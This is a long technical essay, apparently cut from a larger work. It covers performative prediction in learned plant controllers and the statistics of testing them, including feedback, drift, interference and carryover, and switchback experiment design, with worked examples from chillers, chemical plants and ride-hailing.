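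With μ and ε both equal to 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and eventually the stable value, 0.25. When X is +1, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads, which is correct. The optimal model forecasts 83%, but the true chance is 77%. It is less well calibrated but has a slightly lower squared error (0.183 against 0.188), because using it makes heads more likely and the outcome easier to predict.

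"Optimal" here means having the lowest prediction error. If using a model caused every machine to fail, and the model had predicted this, its error would be zero. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, which improves the prediction, from steering, which changes the outcome. Plant operators who want fewer failures or lower energy use have to measure those directly.

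Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond mildly enough to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that in general they can be far apart. If the crew services only machines with a forecast above 50%, the flagged machines have no stable forecast, because a forecast of 80% leads to a failure rate of 10% and a forecast of 10% leads to a rate of 80%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there may be no single stable model when feedback is strong.

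Engineers can check whether a model is stable using only the data that it produces while in use. To show that it is optimal, they would need to know how every alternative would perform on the data that alternative would produce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain this difference in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. They knew of no study that had built a dataset by deploying a series of models in the real world and recording how the data changed. Experiments on performative prediction have therefore relied on simulated responses, and the size of the effects in real plants remains largely unknown.

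### What a controller stops learning

A controller that retrains on the results of its own choices can keep making the same poor choice. Suppose a cooling plant can use a chilled-water setpoint of 44, 46 or 48°F, and under certain recurring conditions these would draw 500, 480 and 470 kW. The early log contains only a few records at 48°F, and by chance they lead the model to forecast 490 kW for that setpoint, so the controller picks 46°F. Each retraining makes the forecast for 46°F more accurate but leaves the forecast for 48°F at 490 kW, so the controller keeps picking 46°F. The plant draws 10 kW more than it needs to, even though the model is stable and its forecasts for the setpoint it uses are accurate.

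If the model had instead forecast 460 kW for 48°F, the controller would have tried it, measured 470 kW and corrected the forecast. Errors that make an action look too good tend to disappear with use in this way. An error that makes an action look too bad can last indefinitely, because the controller avoids the action and the plant never produces a result to compare with the forecast. Monitoring forecast accuracy therefore catches only the first kind of error.

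*Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (2021) gives an exact example with two inputs. If the second input's effect is first estimated to be zero, the best controller for that estimate sets that input to zero. The next batch of data contains no information about the input's effect, so the estimate remains zero in every later round. Researchers call this incomplete learning.

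A controller can also use an input without learning about it. As each retraining changes the controller less, its choices can become almost as regular as the old valve rule's, and its records almost as uninformative. *Regret Analysis of Certainty Equivalence Policies in Continuous-Time Linear-Quadratic Systems* (2022) describes this problem for linear systems.

The common practice of retraining only on recent records speeds this up. If engineers use the latest 90 days, then 90 days after launch the training data contain nothing from the commissioning tests or the old rules. BCOOLER made exploratory choices in 5% of cycles, which kept some variation in its records. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find a general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

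### Results that overrides hide

In advisory mode, operators also decide which of the controller's recommendations to carry out, and only those produce results. Suppose a controller recommends shutting down the second chiller 100 times. The building would stay cool after 80 of these shutdowns and run short of cooling after the other 20. The operators know the building well, so they reject 18 of the 20 bad recommendations, along with 10 of the good ones. They carry out 72 shutdowns, of which 70 go well.

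The log now shows a success rate of 97%, but without the operators the rate would be 80%. A manager could mistake the 97% for evidence that the operators are no longer needed, and retraining the model on the 72 accepted shutdowns would repeat the error. The operators were right to reject 18 of the other 28 recommendations and wrong to reject 10, but the log cannot show this because it doesn't record what would have happened had those recommendations been accepted.

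Comparing accepted with rejected recommendations doesn't solve this, because operators' reasons for accepting or rejecting them confound the comparison. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) makes a similar point about experts' predictions.

An override can also make the record inaccurate. If the controller recommends 48°F and the operator enters 45°F, a log that stores only the recommendation will pair 48°F with the results of 45°F.

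### Telling feedback from drift

Plants also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Deposits build up inside heat-exchanger tubes, a process called fouling, and gradually make a chiller use more power for the same cooling. Recalibrating a sensor can shift its readings by a degree in a minute, although the water is no warmer. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) call such changes "intrinsic drift" and those caused by a model's predictions "performative drift". Standard drift detectors can detect that the data have changed but cannot distinguish between the two kinds.

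*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers outcomes that depend partly on the forecast in use. Their average is s + βf, where f is the forecast, s is the part that doesn't depend on it and β is the strength of the feedback. Retraining sets the next forecast to this average, so each change in the forecast is β times the previous change. If three successive models forecast 100, 110 and 115 kW for the same conditions, the changes are 10 and 5 kW, so β = 0.5 and s = 60 kW. Further retraining would move the forecast towards 120 kW.

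That calculation assumes s and β stay constant. The same three forecasts could also come from a plant with no feedback, in which fouling raised the power draw to 110 kW and then to 115 kW. Hardt shows that once the environment also drifts, the ratio of successive changes no longer indicates the strength of the feedback.

Engineers can use other records to tell the causes apart. Errors from fouling should grow slowly under both the learned controller and the old rules, and shrink after a crew cleans the tubes. Errors from recalibration should begin when the technician's log shows the sensor was recalibrated, and a second sensor in the same pipe should show no jump. Errors from feedback should appear when the controller takes over and fade when the old rules run the plant again in similar conditions. To make these comparisons, engineers need the forecast, the recommended action, the action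 carried out, who chose it and why, the model version, and the dates of cleaning and calibration.

The causes of drift can overlap. A controller that saves pump power by slowing the water may also speed up fouling. The controller then causes part of the drift, and restoring the old rules won't immediately remove it. Kehrenberg and colleagues call a setting stateful when the response depends on earlier conditions as well as on the current model. *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Cai, Han and Cao, 2024) extends the idea of a stable model to plants whose dynamics depend on the controller's policy.

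The missing evidence for the 100 flagged machines is how often similar machines fail when nobody services them. Ideally, those unserviced machines would be chosen at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl derive a formula for how large two groups must be, at minimum, for a standard statistical test to reveal a difference between them. If 80% of unserviced machines and 10% of serviced ones would fail, the formula gives about 4 machines per group. If servicing lowered the rate only to 75%, it gives about 536 per group. Tests with these minimum sizes would still often miss a real effect.

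## Why ordinary A/B tests fail on a physical plant

Randomly leaving some flagged machines unserviced works as a test because there are a hundred of them and servicing one pump doesn't affect the next. A controller that runs a whole plant offers neither advantage. The calculations in an A/B test depend on conditions that are common on websites but rare in plants.

### What the test assumes

Suppose a shop's website randomly assigns 10,000 visitors to its old checkout page and another 10,000 to a new one. In the first group 500 people buy something, and in the second 580 do. The difference is 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.32 points. A difference two and a half times its standard error would rarely arise by chance, so the owner has good evidence that the new page sells more.

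This calculation needs many comparable visitors, so that the two groups differ in little except the page they saw. Purchases also have to be common enough to count. The page one visitor sees must not affect what another visitor buys, and a page somebody saw last week must not affect what they buy today. When treating one unit changes the results of another, statisticians call it interference. Wen, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* that A/B testing methods typically assume there is no interference, and that experiments which assign treatments over time can violate this assumption.

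### One plant and changing weather

An ordinary A/B test on a website splits visitors into two groups. A building with one chiller plant can't be split this way, so engineers run the old rules for some days or weeks and then the learned controller. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) describes the difficulty in terms of potential outcomes. Each period has one possible result under the old treatment and another under the new one, and the experimenter sees at most one of them. The same is true of each website visitor, but a website can average over thousands of visitors who arrive in the same week, while a single plant has to be compared across different weeks that may have little in common.

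Suppose a plant draws 500 kW under the old rules, plus 15 kW for every degree Celsius that the outdoor temperature rises. The learned controller would save 25 kW in any weather. Engineers run the old rules for a fortnight and the new controller for the next fortnight, which is 2 degrees warmer. The plant then draws 500 − 25 + 30 = 505 kW, so a controller that saves 5% appears to increase power use by 1%. If the second fortnight had been 2 degrees cooler, the same controller would have appeared to save 11%. A new tenant or a public holiday can distort the comparison in the same way.

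Tossing a coin each morning to choose the controller removes any systematic link between the controller and the weather, but chance differences in weather remain. If daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 4 degrees, the average temperatures of two random groups of 45 days will typically differ by about 0.8 degrees. In this plant, that difference corresponds to about 13 kW, or half of the saving the engineers want to measure.

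### Two chillers on one water loop

In a plant with two chillers, engineers can't fairly test a learned controller by putting it on chiller A and leaving chiller B under the old rules, because both chillers cool the same building. Suppose each chiller draws 60 + 0.3L + 0.0005L² kW when it carries a load of L tons, whichever controller runs it. This curve is invented, but it agrees with the chiller records that Luo and colleagues examined. The building needs 800 tons of cooling, and before the trial the chillers share it equally. The learned controller then cuts the flow of water through chiller A, and the rest has to go through chiller B.

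| | Chiller A (new controller) | Chiller B (old rules) | Whole plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 400 tons, 260 kW | 400 tons, 260 kW | 800 tons, 520 kW |
| During the trial | 300 tons, 195 kW | 500 tons, 335 kW | 800 tons, 530 kW |

Chiller A now draws 42% less power than chiller B, but the plant draws 10 kW more than before. Dividing power by load doesn't fix the comparison. Chiller A still uses 0.65 kW per ton, while chiller B has gone from 0.65 to 0.67 because the extra load makes it less efficient. The treated chiller looks better only because the trial made the other one worse. If engineers installed the controller on both chillers, the apparent advantage would disappear, because two chillers that must deliver 800 tons between them can't both shift load to the other.

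Interference can also reverse the sign of a result. Suppose 100 grid batteries have old controllers that sell electricity at a steady €70 per megawatt-hour. A new controller sells in the evening instead, when the price starts at €100 and falls by €0.40 for each battery that sells then. In a trial with 50 batteries on the new controller, the evening price is €80, so the treated batteries earn €10 more per megawatt-hour than the others. With all 100 on the new controller, the price falls to €60, and every battery earns €10 less per megawatt-hour than it did under the old one.

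Ride-hailing companies have the same problem. If a company tries a new pricing algorithm on some of a city's drivers, those drivers change their behaviour, which affects what the other drivers earn. Bojinov and colleagues explain that practitioners handle this by treating the whole city as one unit and switching it between the two algorithms over time. Engineers could do the same with the chillers by running both under the same controller and measuring the whole plant's power draw. That removes the interference between the chillers, but the engineers again have only one plant to test.

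### Heat, stock and wear

When a single unit alternates between treatments, an earlier treatment can still affect results measured after the switch. This is called carryover. Bojinov and colleagues handle it by assuming that a result depends only on the current treatment and those of a fixed number of earlier periods. They cite the example of surge pricing, whose effect on a ride-hailing platform typically fades within one or two hours.

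In a physical plant, one day's control decisions can affect the days that follow. Concrete floors hold heat overnight, and a tank of half-finished product may take days to work through. Suppose a building needs 10,000 kWh of electricity a day for cooling, and the learned controller stops cooling early each evening, which leaves heat in the walls that takes 500 kWh to remove the next morning. Used every day, this controller saves nothing, because each day it puts off 500 kWh of work but has to do the 500 kWh left from the day before. If a trial alternates daily between this controller and the old rules, however, the leftover work always falls on the old rules' days. The learned controller's days use 9,500 kWh and the others use 10,500, so it appears to save almost 10%.

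Randomising the order reduces this error but doesn't remove it. With a coin toss each morning, half of the learned controller's days follow another of its own days, and its average rises to 9,750 kWh. The old rules start with the leftover heat on half of their days and average 10,250 kWh. The trial would still show a saving of about 5% where none exists, and a longer trial would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong figure.

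Carryover can hide a real effect too. Wen and colleagues report that in ride-hailing experiments the ordinary two-sample t-test, which compares two averages, often fails to capture carryover effects and frequently gives insignificant results. They treat each day as an independent repetition, which is plausible there because orders dwindle between 1 and 5 a.m., but a chemical plant that runs day and night has no such pause.

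Some of a controller's effects outlast any practical trial. The chemical company Evonik and Imubit, which supplies AI for process plants, have started a pilot in Singapore that focuses on how much life remains in a catalyst, the material that speeds up a reaction (Evonik and Imubit, 2026). Catalysts lose activity with use, so if one controller ran such a process harder in the first half of a trial, the controller in the second half would start with a more worn catalyst and look worse as a result. Similarly, a cooling controller that starts and stops compressors more often may save electricity for 90 days but make a bearing fail early, and nobody would see that failure for three years.

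### 25,920 rows from 90 assignments

A plant that records its power draw every five minutes for 90 days produces 25,920 rows. If engineers choose the controller once a day, the trial contains only 90 assignments. Treating every row as a separate result overstates the sample size, because the 288 readings from each day share the same controller and similar weather and occupancy.

Suppose the plant's average draw varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 50 kW, and readings within a day vary around that day's average with a standard deviation of 30 kW. An analyst who treats the rows as independent gets a standard error of 0.7 kW for the difference between the controllers. The correct figure is 10.5 kW, which comes from comparing the 45 daily averages under one controller with the 45 under the other. A measured saving of 10 kW would therefore be indistinguishable from luck, but the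 analyst would think it certain because it is about 14 of the smaller standard errors.

If n readings from one day have a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the overall average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent readings, according to a formula from survey statistics. In this plant, ρ is 50²/(50² + 30²), or about 0.74, and n is 288, so the factor is 212. The 25,920 rows therefore contain about as much information as 122 independent readings. Recording the power draw every second would produce 7.8 million rows and almost no further information about the controllers.

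Wen and colleagues derive the same penalty for designs that keep one policy all day. The error of the estimate then depends on the sum of the day's errors, and the variance of that sum is larger when the errors are positively correlated. For two errors with variance σ² and a correlation of 0.8, it is 3.6σ², compared with 2σ² if they were independent. Switching policies between the two readings would make the estimate depend on the difference between the errors, which has a variance of only 0.4σ². But on a plant with long carryover, such quick changes would mix the two controllers' effects, so designs for switching a single plant have to balance correlated errors against carryover.

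With 90 valid data points, moderate savings are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true saving of 10 kW at the usual 5% significance level, the plant above would need about 784 days of daily switching, or more than two years. If outdoor temperature explained enough of the variation to reduce the daily standard deviation to 20 kW, the plant would need about 126 days. Ride-hailing companies have a similar problem. According to Wen and colleagues, they seldom run experiments for more than two weeks and typically look for effects of 0.5% to 2%.

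Switching less often reduces the number of assignments further. A 90-day trial with weekly switching has about 13 assignments. A trial that runs the old rules for 45 days and the new controller for the next 45 has one changeover, regardless of how many rows of data are recorded.

### Failures too rare to count

Operators worry more about an interlock tripping, or something worse, than about a 2% difference in electricity use. A trial that records no such event is weaker evidence than it appears. If trips occur independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). Setting this chance to 5% gives λ = ln 20 / T. Since ln 20 ≈ 3, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three.

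A 90-day trial with no trips is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 12 trips a year. A plant that had 12 a year would get through 90 days without one about one time in twenty. If the learned controller ran on only half of the days, its upper limit would double to about 24 a year. To show that the rate is below one in ten years, the operators would need about 30 years without a trip. A single trip during that time would raise the requirement to about 47 years.

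Comparing two controllers is even harder. Suppose the old rules cause one trip a year and the learned controller causes two. If each runs for 45 days, the expected numbers of trips are 0.12 and 0.25. About 69% of such trials would end with no trips, so the engineers would see no sign that the learned controller trips the plant twice as often.

They can count milder events instead, such as minutes when refrigerant pressure is close to its limit. These are frequent enough to compare, and an increase would be a good reason to stop the trial. A low count is less reassuring, because the worst failures may come from a broken sensor or a heatwave rather than a gradual drift towards the limit. The rule of three also assumes that conditions during the trial resemble those that follow.

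A well-run trial can measure average energy use, typical room temperatures and how often a common alarm sounds, but it can't establish that a controller won't cause a disaster once in ten years. Confidence about that has to come from physical limits on what the controller can do.

### Evonik's 6% and before-and-after comparison

Most plants skip random assignment and compare the months before a new system with the months after. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical maker, did this with a dashboard for operators who separate 1-butene from similar molecules by steam-heated distillation. The dashboard shows operating conditions that a model recommends, and the operators decide whether to use them. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, a study by the company's researchers associated the dashboard with an average 6% reduction in daily steam consumption after its introduction in late 2024,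 while the product stayed within specification.

Evonik notes that historical data cover only some of the states a plant can be in, so the team checked a physics-based simulation against real operation, ran it for more than a million situations and trained the model on the results. This gives the model a stronger basis than one fitted only to old operating records and makes a real saving more plausible, but it does not show how much of the 6% came from the dashboard.

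It is also unclear which quantity the 6% refers to. Chemical Processing applies it to daily steam, while Evonik reports about 6% for "specific" steam, which normally means steam per unit of product. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a column needs 20 tonnes of steam a day to stay hot and another 1.6 tonnes for each tonne of product. It uses 100 tonnes of steam to make 50 tonnes of product, and 92 to make 45. Daily steam falls by 8% only because the plant makes less, while steam per tonne of product rises by 2%.

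Several other changes could have produced a drop of this size. The feed's composition varies, so it may have become easier to separate. Cooler weather changes how a column's condenser performs, and a crew may have cleaned a heat exchanger during the same months. Companies also tend to start energy projects where consumption has recently been high, and some of that excess would have disappeared anyway. Chemical Processing mentions no adjustment for output, feed or weather, although the study itself may include one.

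Another possibility is that the saving is real but the model caused less of it. Evonik explains that such plants often use more steam than necessary, as a safety reserve, so that the product always meets its specification. Operators may reduce this reserve because a dashboard draws their attention to steam, whatever the quality of its recommendations. A simple display of today's steam use beside last month's might have achieved part of the same saving. Evonik is developing automatic transfer of the model's results to the control system, but nobody has shown that the 6% saving would continue without operators choosing which recommendations to follow.

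Engineers can improve a before-and-after comparison by fitting a model of steam use to the earlier period, with output, feed and weather as inputs, and using it to predict steam use in the later period. The estimated saving is the prediction minus the actual use. The model accounts only for measured factors, and it becomes unreliable if the later period has feeds or temperatures that the earlier one lacked. Comparison with a similar column that has no dashboard would also help. If that column's steam use fell by 4% over the same months, a fair estimate of the dashboard's effect would be about 2%.

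The choice of baseline period also matters. If monthly steam use varies at random with a standard deviation of 3%, the worst of twelve months will be about 5% above average. A team that chooses its baseline afterwards can pick that month and find a 5% saving without changing anything. Evonik and Imubit plan to establish baselines and measurement methods during the Singapore pilot, while the model only informs operators and engineers, so they can at least settle on the comparison before deciding whether to go further.

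Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* describes learned controllers on a Saudi unit that strips acid gases from natural gas with a liquid called amine. It reports preliminary reductions of 10–15% in amine and steam consumption and roughly 5% in power use, but doesn't give a baseline period. The suppliers introduced the controllers one subsection at a time. Staggered starts can help separate a controller's effect from the weather's, but the subsections of a gas plant feed each other, so changes in one would affect the others and complicate the comparison.

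### Operators who know which controller is running

Operators can usually tell which controller is running their plant, and may behave differently because of it. They may watch the new controller more closely and repair a faulty sensor they would otherwise have left for a week. Operators who distrust it may take over at the first odd reading. If the extra attention fades after the test, the controller will perform worse in ordinary use.

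Operator overrides can make a learned controller appear to save energy when it doesn't. Suppose the learned controller and the old rules perform equally well, and each is assigned 45 days: 36 ordinary days that draw 480 kW and 9 very hot days that draw 580 kW. Both should average 500 kW. But on the 9 hot days assigned to the learned controller, nervous operators switch back to the old rules. If the analyst groups the days by which controller actually ran, the learned controller has 36 ordinary days at 480 kW and the old rules have 54 days averaging 513 kW, so the learned controller appears to save 6.5%.

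Grouping the days by their randomly assigned controller gives the correct answer, 500 kW for each. This comparison measures the effect of making the learned controller available to these operators. If the controller saves energy, that effect is smaller than the effect of running it continuously. Bojinov and colleagues' method assumes that the assigned treatment is always carried out, which is untrue whenever operators override the controller.

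### Where an ordinary A/B test works

A company with 200 similar shops, each with its own rooftop air conditioner, can run an ordinary A/B test. It picks 100 shops at random for the learned controller, leaves the rest on the old one for a year, and compares each shop's electricity use with its own use the year before. Both groups go through the same summer. Each shop keeps one controller throughout, so nothing carries over from one treatment to the other. An air conditioner in one town also doesn't shift its load to one in another town.

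The sample size is the number of shops, however many readings each one provides. If the yearly changes have a standard deviation of 8% between shops, the standard error of the comparison is about 1.1 percentage points, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting a saving of about 3%. The fleet also helps with rare failures. One hundred shops running for a year without a failure provide 100 unit-years, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 per hundred units a year. That limit holds only if failures are independent. A software fault that appears only above 40°C could stop all the air conditioners on the same afternoon, and a year without such a hot day would not reveal it.

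Separate buildings can still interfere with each other if there are enough of them. A hundred air conditioners that all postpone cooling until the evening have little effect on a national grid, but a million could shift peak demand. The test result is also an average across the fleet, so a saving of 3% could mean that half of the shops save 8% and the other half use 2% more, and a manager would not know which half their shop is in.

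## The experiment layer between prediction and actuation

To test a controller on a single plant, engineers have to vary how the plant runs from one hour or day to the next and keep records good enough to show what each change caused. The experiment layer is the software that does this. It sits between the controller, which proposes actions, and the building management system, which sends commands to the machines.

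### From proposal to recorded result

Suppose the old rules propose a chilled-water setpoint of 44°F and the learned controller proposes 46°F. The experiment layer records both proposals and the forecast for each. If it recorded only the final command, engineers couldn't tell how often the two controllers disagreed. They need to know this because they can't learn which controller is better from periods when the two agree.

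The layer then randomizes how the plant is controlled. It can randomly pick one of the two controllers to run for five minutes or a whole day, or it can keep one controller running and add a small random change to its action. Without randomization, the choice would depend on the weather or an operator's judgement, and the log would contain the same confounding that produced the backwards valve model.

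The layer must log the probability of each choice when it makes it. In the 5% of cycles when BCOOLER explores, it picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). Luo and colleagues set β to 0.01, so a candidate that scores 100 points higher is 2.7 times as likely to be picked. BCOOLER also generates its candidates partly at random, so engineers can't work out the probability later from the chosen action alone. Without it, they can't reweight the log to evaluate a different controller.

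The layer next sends the command and waits for confirmation of what the equipment received. The building management system may change a command, so the log should record the requested setpoint, the setpoint the system passed on and the temperature the water reached. If the system halved every change and the log recorded only requests, a model trained on the log would learn that each degree saves half as much power as it does. The log should also record the software version, because engineers may change the program that turns actions into commands, as they did several times during BCOOLER's trials.

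Filling gaps in sensor data can match a result to the wrong command. BCOOLER fills short gaps with earlier readings, which is reasonable when it needs an input for its next decision. But if the setpoint rose from 44°F to 46°F after the 14:00 power reading and the 14:05 reading was missing, filling the gap in the same way would record the power drawn at 44°F as the result of the 46°F setpoint.

A stopping rule specifies in advance what will end the trial. BCOOLER was automatically disengaged if it broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action, and either its developers or the building-systems company could switch it off. A rule for stopping early on good results needs more care. If two controllers are equally good and engineers test for a difference at the 5% level after each tenth of the trial, stopping at the first significant result, they will find a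 false difference about 19% of the time. They can avoid this by testing only once, at a fixed end date, or by dividing the 5% among the ten tests and requiring significance at 0.5% in each.

### What a nudge reveals

The valve plant followed x' = 0.9x + 0.5u + noise, and its old rule always set u to −0.4x, so no amount of data could show what the valve did. Suppose the experiment layer now adds a random nudge with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every valve setting, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. An engineer again fits x' = ax + bu by least squares. The nudge is the only part of u that x doesn't already determine, so it provides all the information about b, the effect of the valve. The standard error of the estimate is the noise divided by the nudge and by the square root of the number of readings:

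1 / (0.1 × √n) = 10/√n.

One day of readings at five-minute intervals (n = 288) gives a standard error of 0.59, larger than the true effect of 0.5. About one such day in five would produce a negative estimate, and the engineer would conclude that opening a heating valve cools the water. After 10,000 readings, or about 35 days, the standard error falls to 0.1. If the engineer only needs to establish that the effect is positive, about 11 days of readings give an 80% chance of an estimate significantly above zero.

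Larger nudges give faster answers but disturb the plant more. The last two columns of the table show how far the temperature typically strays from its target while the nudges continue, and how often a reading is more than 5 degrees too warm.

| Standard deviation of the nudge | Time to reach a standard error of 0.1 | Standard deviation of the temperature | Readings more than 5 degrees too warm |
|---|---|---|---|
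| 0.1 | 35 days | 1.40 degrees | One in 19 days |
| 0.5 | 33 hours | 1.44 degrees | One in 13 days |
| 1 | 8 hours | 1.57 degrees | One in 5 days |
| 2 | 2 hours | 1.98 degrees | One in 14 hours |

If the loss from a deviation grows with its square, the total loss in reaching a given standard error is the same in every row, because doubling the nudge adds four times as much variance to the temperature but cuts the number of readings needed to a quarter. The choice therefore depends on how long the experiment lasts and how large its nudges are. Over 35 days, fouling or a change of season can alter the plant. A two-hour experiment avoids this, but it brings the plant closer to its limits, and a straight-line model may not describe such large movements. From the first row to the last, the typical deviation grows by 41%, while readings above 5 degrees become about 32 times as frequent.

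The equipment also limits how small a nudge can be. BCOOLER has to change each continuous setting in whole steps because the machines can't hold it more precisely, so a nudge smaller than one step would have no effect. Engineers can nudge several settings at once if they randomize each one independently, because a regression can then separate the effects.

A nudge must also last long enough for its effect to appear. BCOOLER could change a flow setpoint every five minutes, but a constraint prevented chillers from turning on and off more than once every two hours. That allows 288 flow changes a day but only about 12 changes to the number of chillers, so engineers would need far longer to learn what an extra chiller does.

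### Switching one plant between two controllers

Nudges show what an action does near its usual value, but to compare a whole controller with the old rules, engineers have to let each of them run the plant. In a switchback experiment, they divide the trial into blocks of time and toss a coin at the start of each block to choose which controller runs the plant, so two neighbouring blocks may get the same one.

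Bojinov and colleagues work out how long the blocks should be by finding the design with the smallest worst-case error over all the results the plant could produce. They prove that every toss should use a fair coin. If carryover lasts m periods, the blocks should also last m periods, except for the first and last, which should last 2m. With two hours of carryover, a 24-hour trial would toss the coin at hour 0, at hour 4, and then every two hours until hour 20. The best interval depends on how long carryover lasts, not on how often the sensors take readings.

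If the coin were tossed more often, one controller would rarely run long enough for the other's influence to fade, and tossing it less often would give fewer independent assignments. In a simulation of 120 periods with two periods of carryover, Bojinov and colleagues found that tossing the coin every period gave a worst-case squared error about 26% larger than their design's. Tossing it every three periods gave an error 4% larger.

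Their estimator uses a reading only if the same controller has run for the current period and the previous m. It then divides the reading by the probability of that happening:

estimated effect = average of [Y × (1 if new throughout) / P(new throughout) − Y × (1 if old throughout) / P(old throughout)],

where Y is the reading. With blocks of length m, most readings count only if two successive tosses agree, so the analysis uses about half of the data.

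This estimator is right on average but can be very far off in a single trial. Take a four-hour trial with one hour of carryover and coin tosses at the start of hours 1 and 3. The analysis leaves out hour 1 because the experiment didn't control what ran before it. Hours 2 and 4 each depend on one toss and get a weight of 2, while hour 3 depends on both and gets a weight of 4. Suppose the plant draws 500 kW whichever controller runs, so the true effect is zero. If both tosses pick the new controller, the estimate is an increase of (2 + 4 + 2) × 500 / 3, or 1,333 kW. If both pick the old one, the estimate is a decrease of the same size, and if the tosses differ, it is zero. The four equally likely estimates average to zero, but half of them are off by more than twice the plant's entire power draw.

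Longer trials reduce this problem, and engineers can reduce it further by subtracting a forecast before applying the weights. If a model built before the trial predicts 500 kW from the weather and time of day, all four estimates become zero. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, similarly recommend removing predictable calendar patterns, because a large average level or strong seasonal variation can hide a small effect.

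Engineers also have to decide how much carryover to assume. In another simulation by Bojinov and colleagues, the true effect was 3 and carryover lasted two periods. Their estimates averaged 3.0 when they assumed either two or three periods, but 2.0 when they assumed one. Assuming three periods instead of two increased the variance by about 50%. If engineers are unsure, it is therefore safer to assume slightly too much carryover than too little.

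### Longer blocks and irregular ones

Plants can also use blocks much longer than the carryover and discard the first readings after each switch, called the burn-in period. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, study systems in which the influence of the past shrinks at a steady rate. The valve plant is one such system, because under its old rule 70% of a deviation carries over from each step to the next, leaving less than 3% after ten steps. In these systems, the error of a standard switchback shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the trial, so halving the error takes a trial eight times as long. With well-chosen burn-in periods, the error shrinks almost as fast as T^(−1/2), so halving it takes a trial only a little more than four times as long.

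The best block length also depends on the balance between correlated errors and carryover. Wen and colleagues examined two ride-hailing datasets and found that most errors were positively correlated, which favours frequent switching if carryover is weak.

Switching between controllers more often can make the estimate much more precise. In the plant whose average draw varied by 50 kW from day to day, 90 days of daily switching gave a standard error of 10.5 kW. If engineers instead split each day into four six-hour blocks and gave two to each controller in random order, differences between days would cancel. The standard error would be about 0.5 kW, even after they dropped the first two hours of each block. Real plants would gain much less, because afternoons differ from nights and neighbouring readings are correlated. If the controller leaves heat in the walls until the next morning, its effects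 would also carry over into later blocks, making the estimate precise but biased.

The order of the blocks matters too. Alternation gives the two controllers equal time, but *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) warns that a regular pattern can line up with other cycles in the system. Suppose a factory cleans a filter every second night, and the plant uses 4% less power the next day. If the trial alternates daily, one controller always gets the day after cleaning and appears to save 4%, however long the trial lasts. The paper proposes drawing the length of each run at random. Engineers who want to keep the equal split can instead toss a coin for each pair of days to decide which controller goes first.

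A company with several plants can both switch controllers over time and compare plants with each other. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (Missault, Masoero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design, developed for products in an online shop, that treats a fixed share of units at each step and every unit equally often. With 20 plants, 10 would run the new controller each day, and each plant would run it on half of the days. This balanced design gave more precise estimates than assigning units by independent coin tosses. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (Zeng, Adjaho and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes redrawing each period's assignment until the two groups have similar recent results.

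Both designs assume that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another unit's results, so they suit separate buildings better than two chillers on one water loop. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) finds that large, volatile units destabilise the estimate as they move between treatments. A hospital in a fleet of small shops could have this effect.

### Tossing the coins again

Operators can also use the coin tosses to test whether a measured saving could be luck. If the choice of controller made no difference in any period, the plant would have produced the same readings under any sequence of tosses. A computer can therefore hold the readings fixed, generate 10,000 new sequences of tosses and calculate the saving each would have shown. If only 100 of them show a saving at least as large as the measured one, the p-value is about 1%. Bojinov and colleagues describe this test, which requires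 no model of the weather or of how readings correlate.

The hypothesis behind it is stricter than most engineers need, because it also rules out temporary effects from switching. Liu and Zhong test only whether running the new controller all the time would give the same results as always running the old one. Before the trial, they group neighbouring blocks into sections. Afterwards, they keep the sections in which one controller ran throughout, drop the first m readings of each, and toss a new coin for each remaining section. They leave all other assignments unchanged, so the test doesn't depend on guesses about what would have happened under a mixture of controllers.

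A section of two blocks has a 50% chance of surviving this selection, and a section of three has a 25% chance. If each block lasts longer than the carryover, every block can be its own section and all survive. The number of sections still limits how strong the evidence can be. Five sections have only 32 possible assignments, and swapping the two controllers in any assignment gives a difference of the same size, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/32, or about 6%. A five-week trial with weekly switching could never reach the usual 5% significance threshold.

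Liu and Zhong also provide a test for whether carryover lasts longer than assumed, which checks whether the readings in a section, after the first m, still depend on which controller ran just before that section. A positive result shows that m is too short, but a negative one may only mean that the trial was too small to detect the dependence, so engineers still need physical reasons for their choice of m. They also shouldn't use the same data to choose m and to test the saving. To distinguish two possible carryover durations, Bojinov and colleagues suggest a trial more than 100 times as long as the carryover, which is over eight days for a two-hour carryover and more than three months for a one-day carryover.

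All these methods assume that a controller can't affect results before it starts, but people can break this assumption. If operators know that the new controller will take over at noon and don't trust it, they may cool the building harder all morning. The extra electricity would then be wrongly attributed to the old rules. Hiding the schedule until each switch prevents this, and Liu and Zhong offer a way to test the data for such early effects.

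### BCOOLER's live trials

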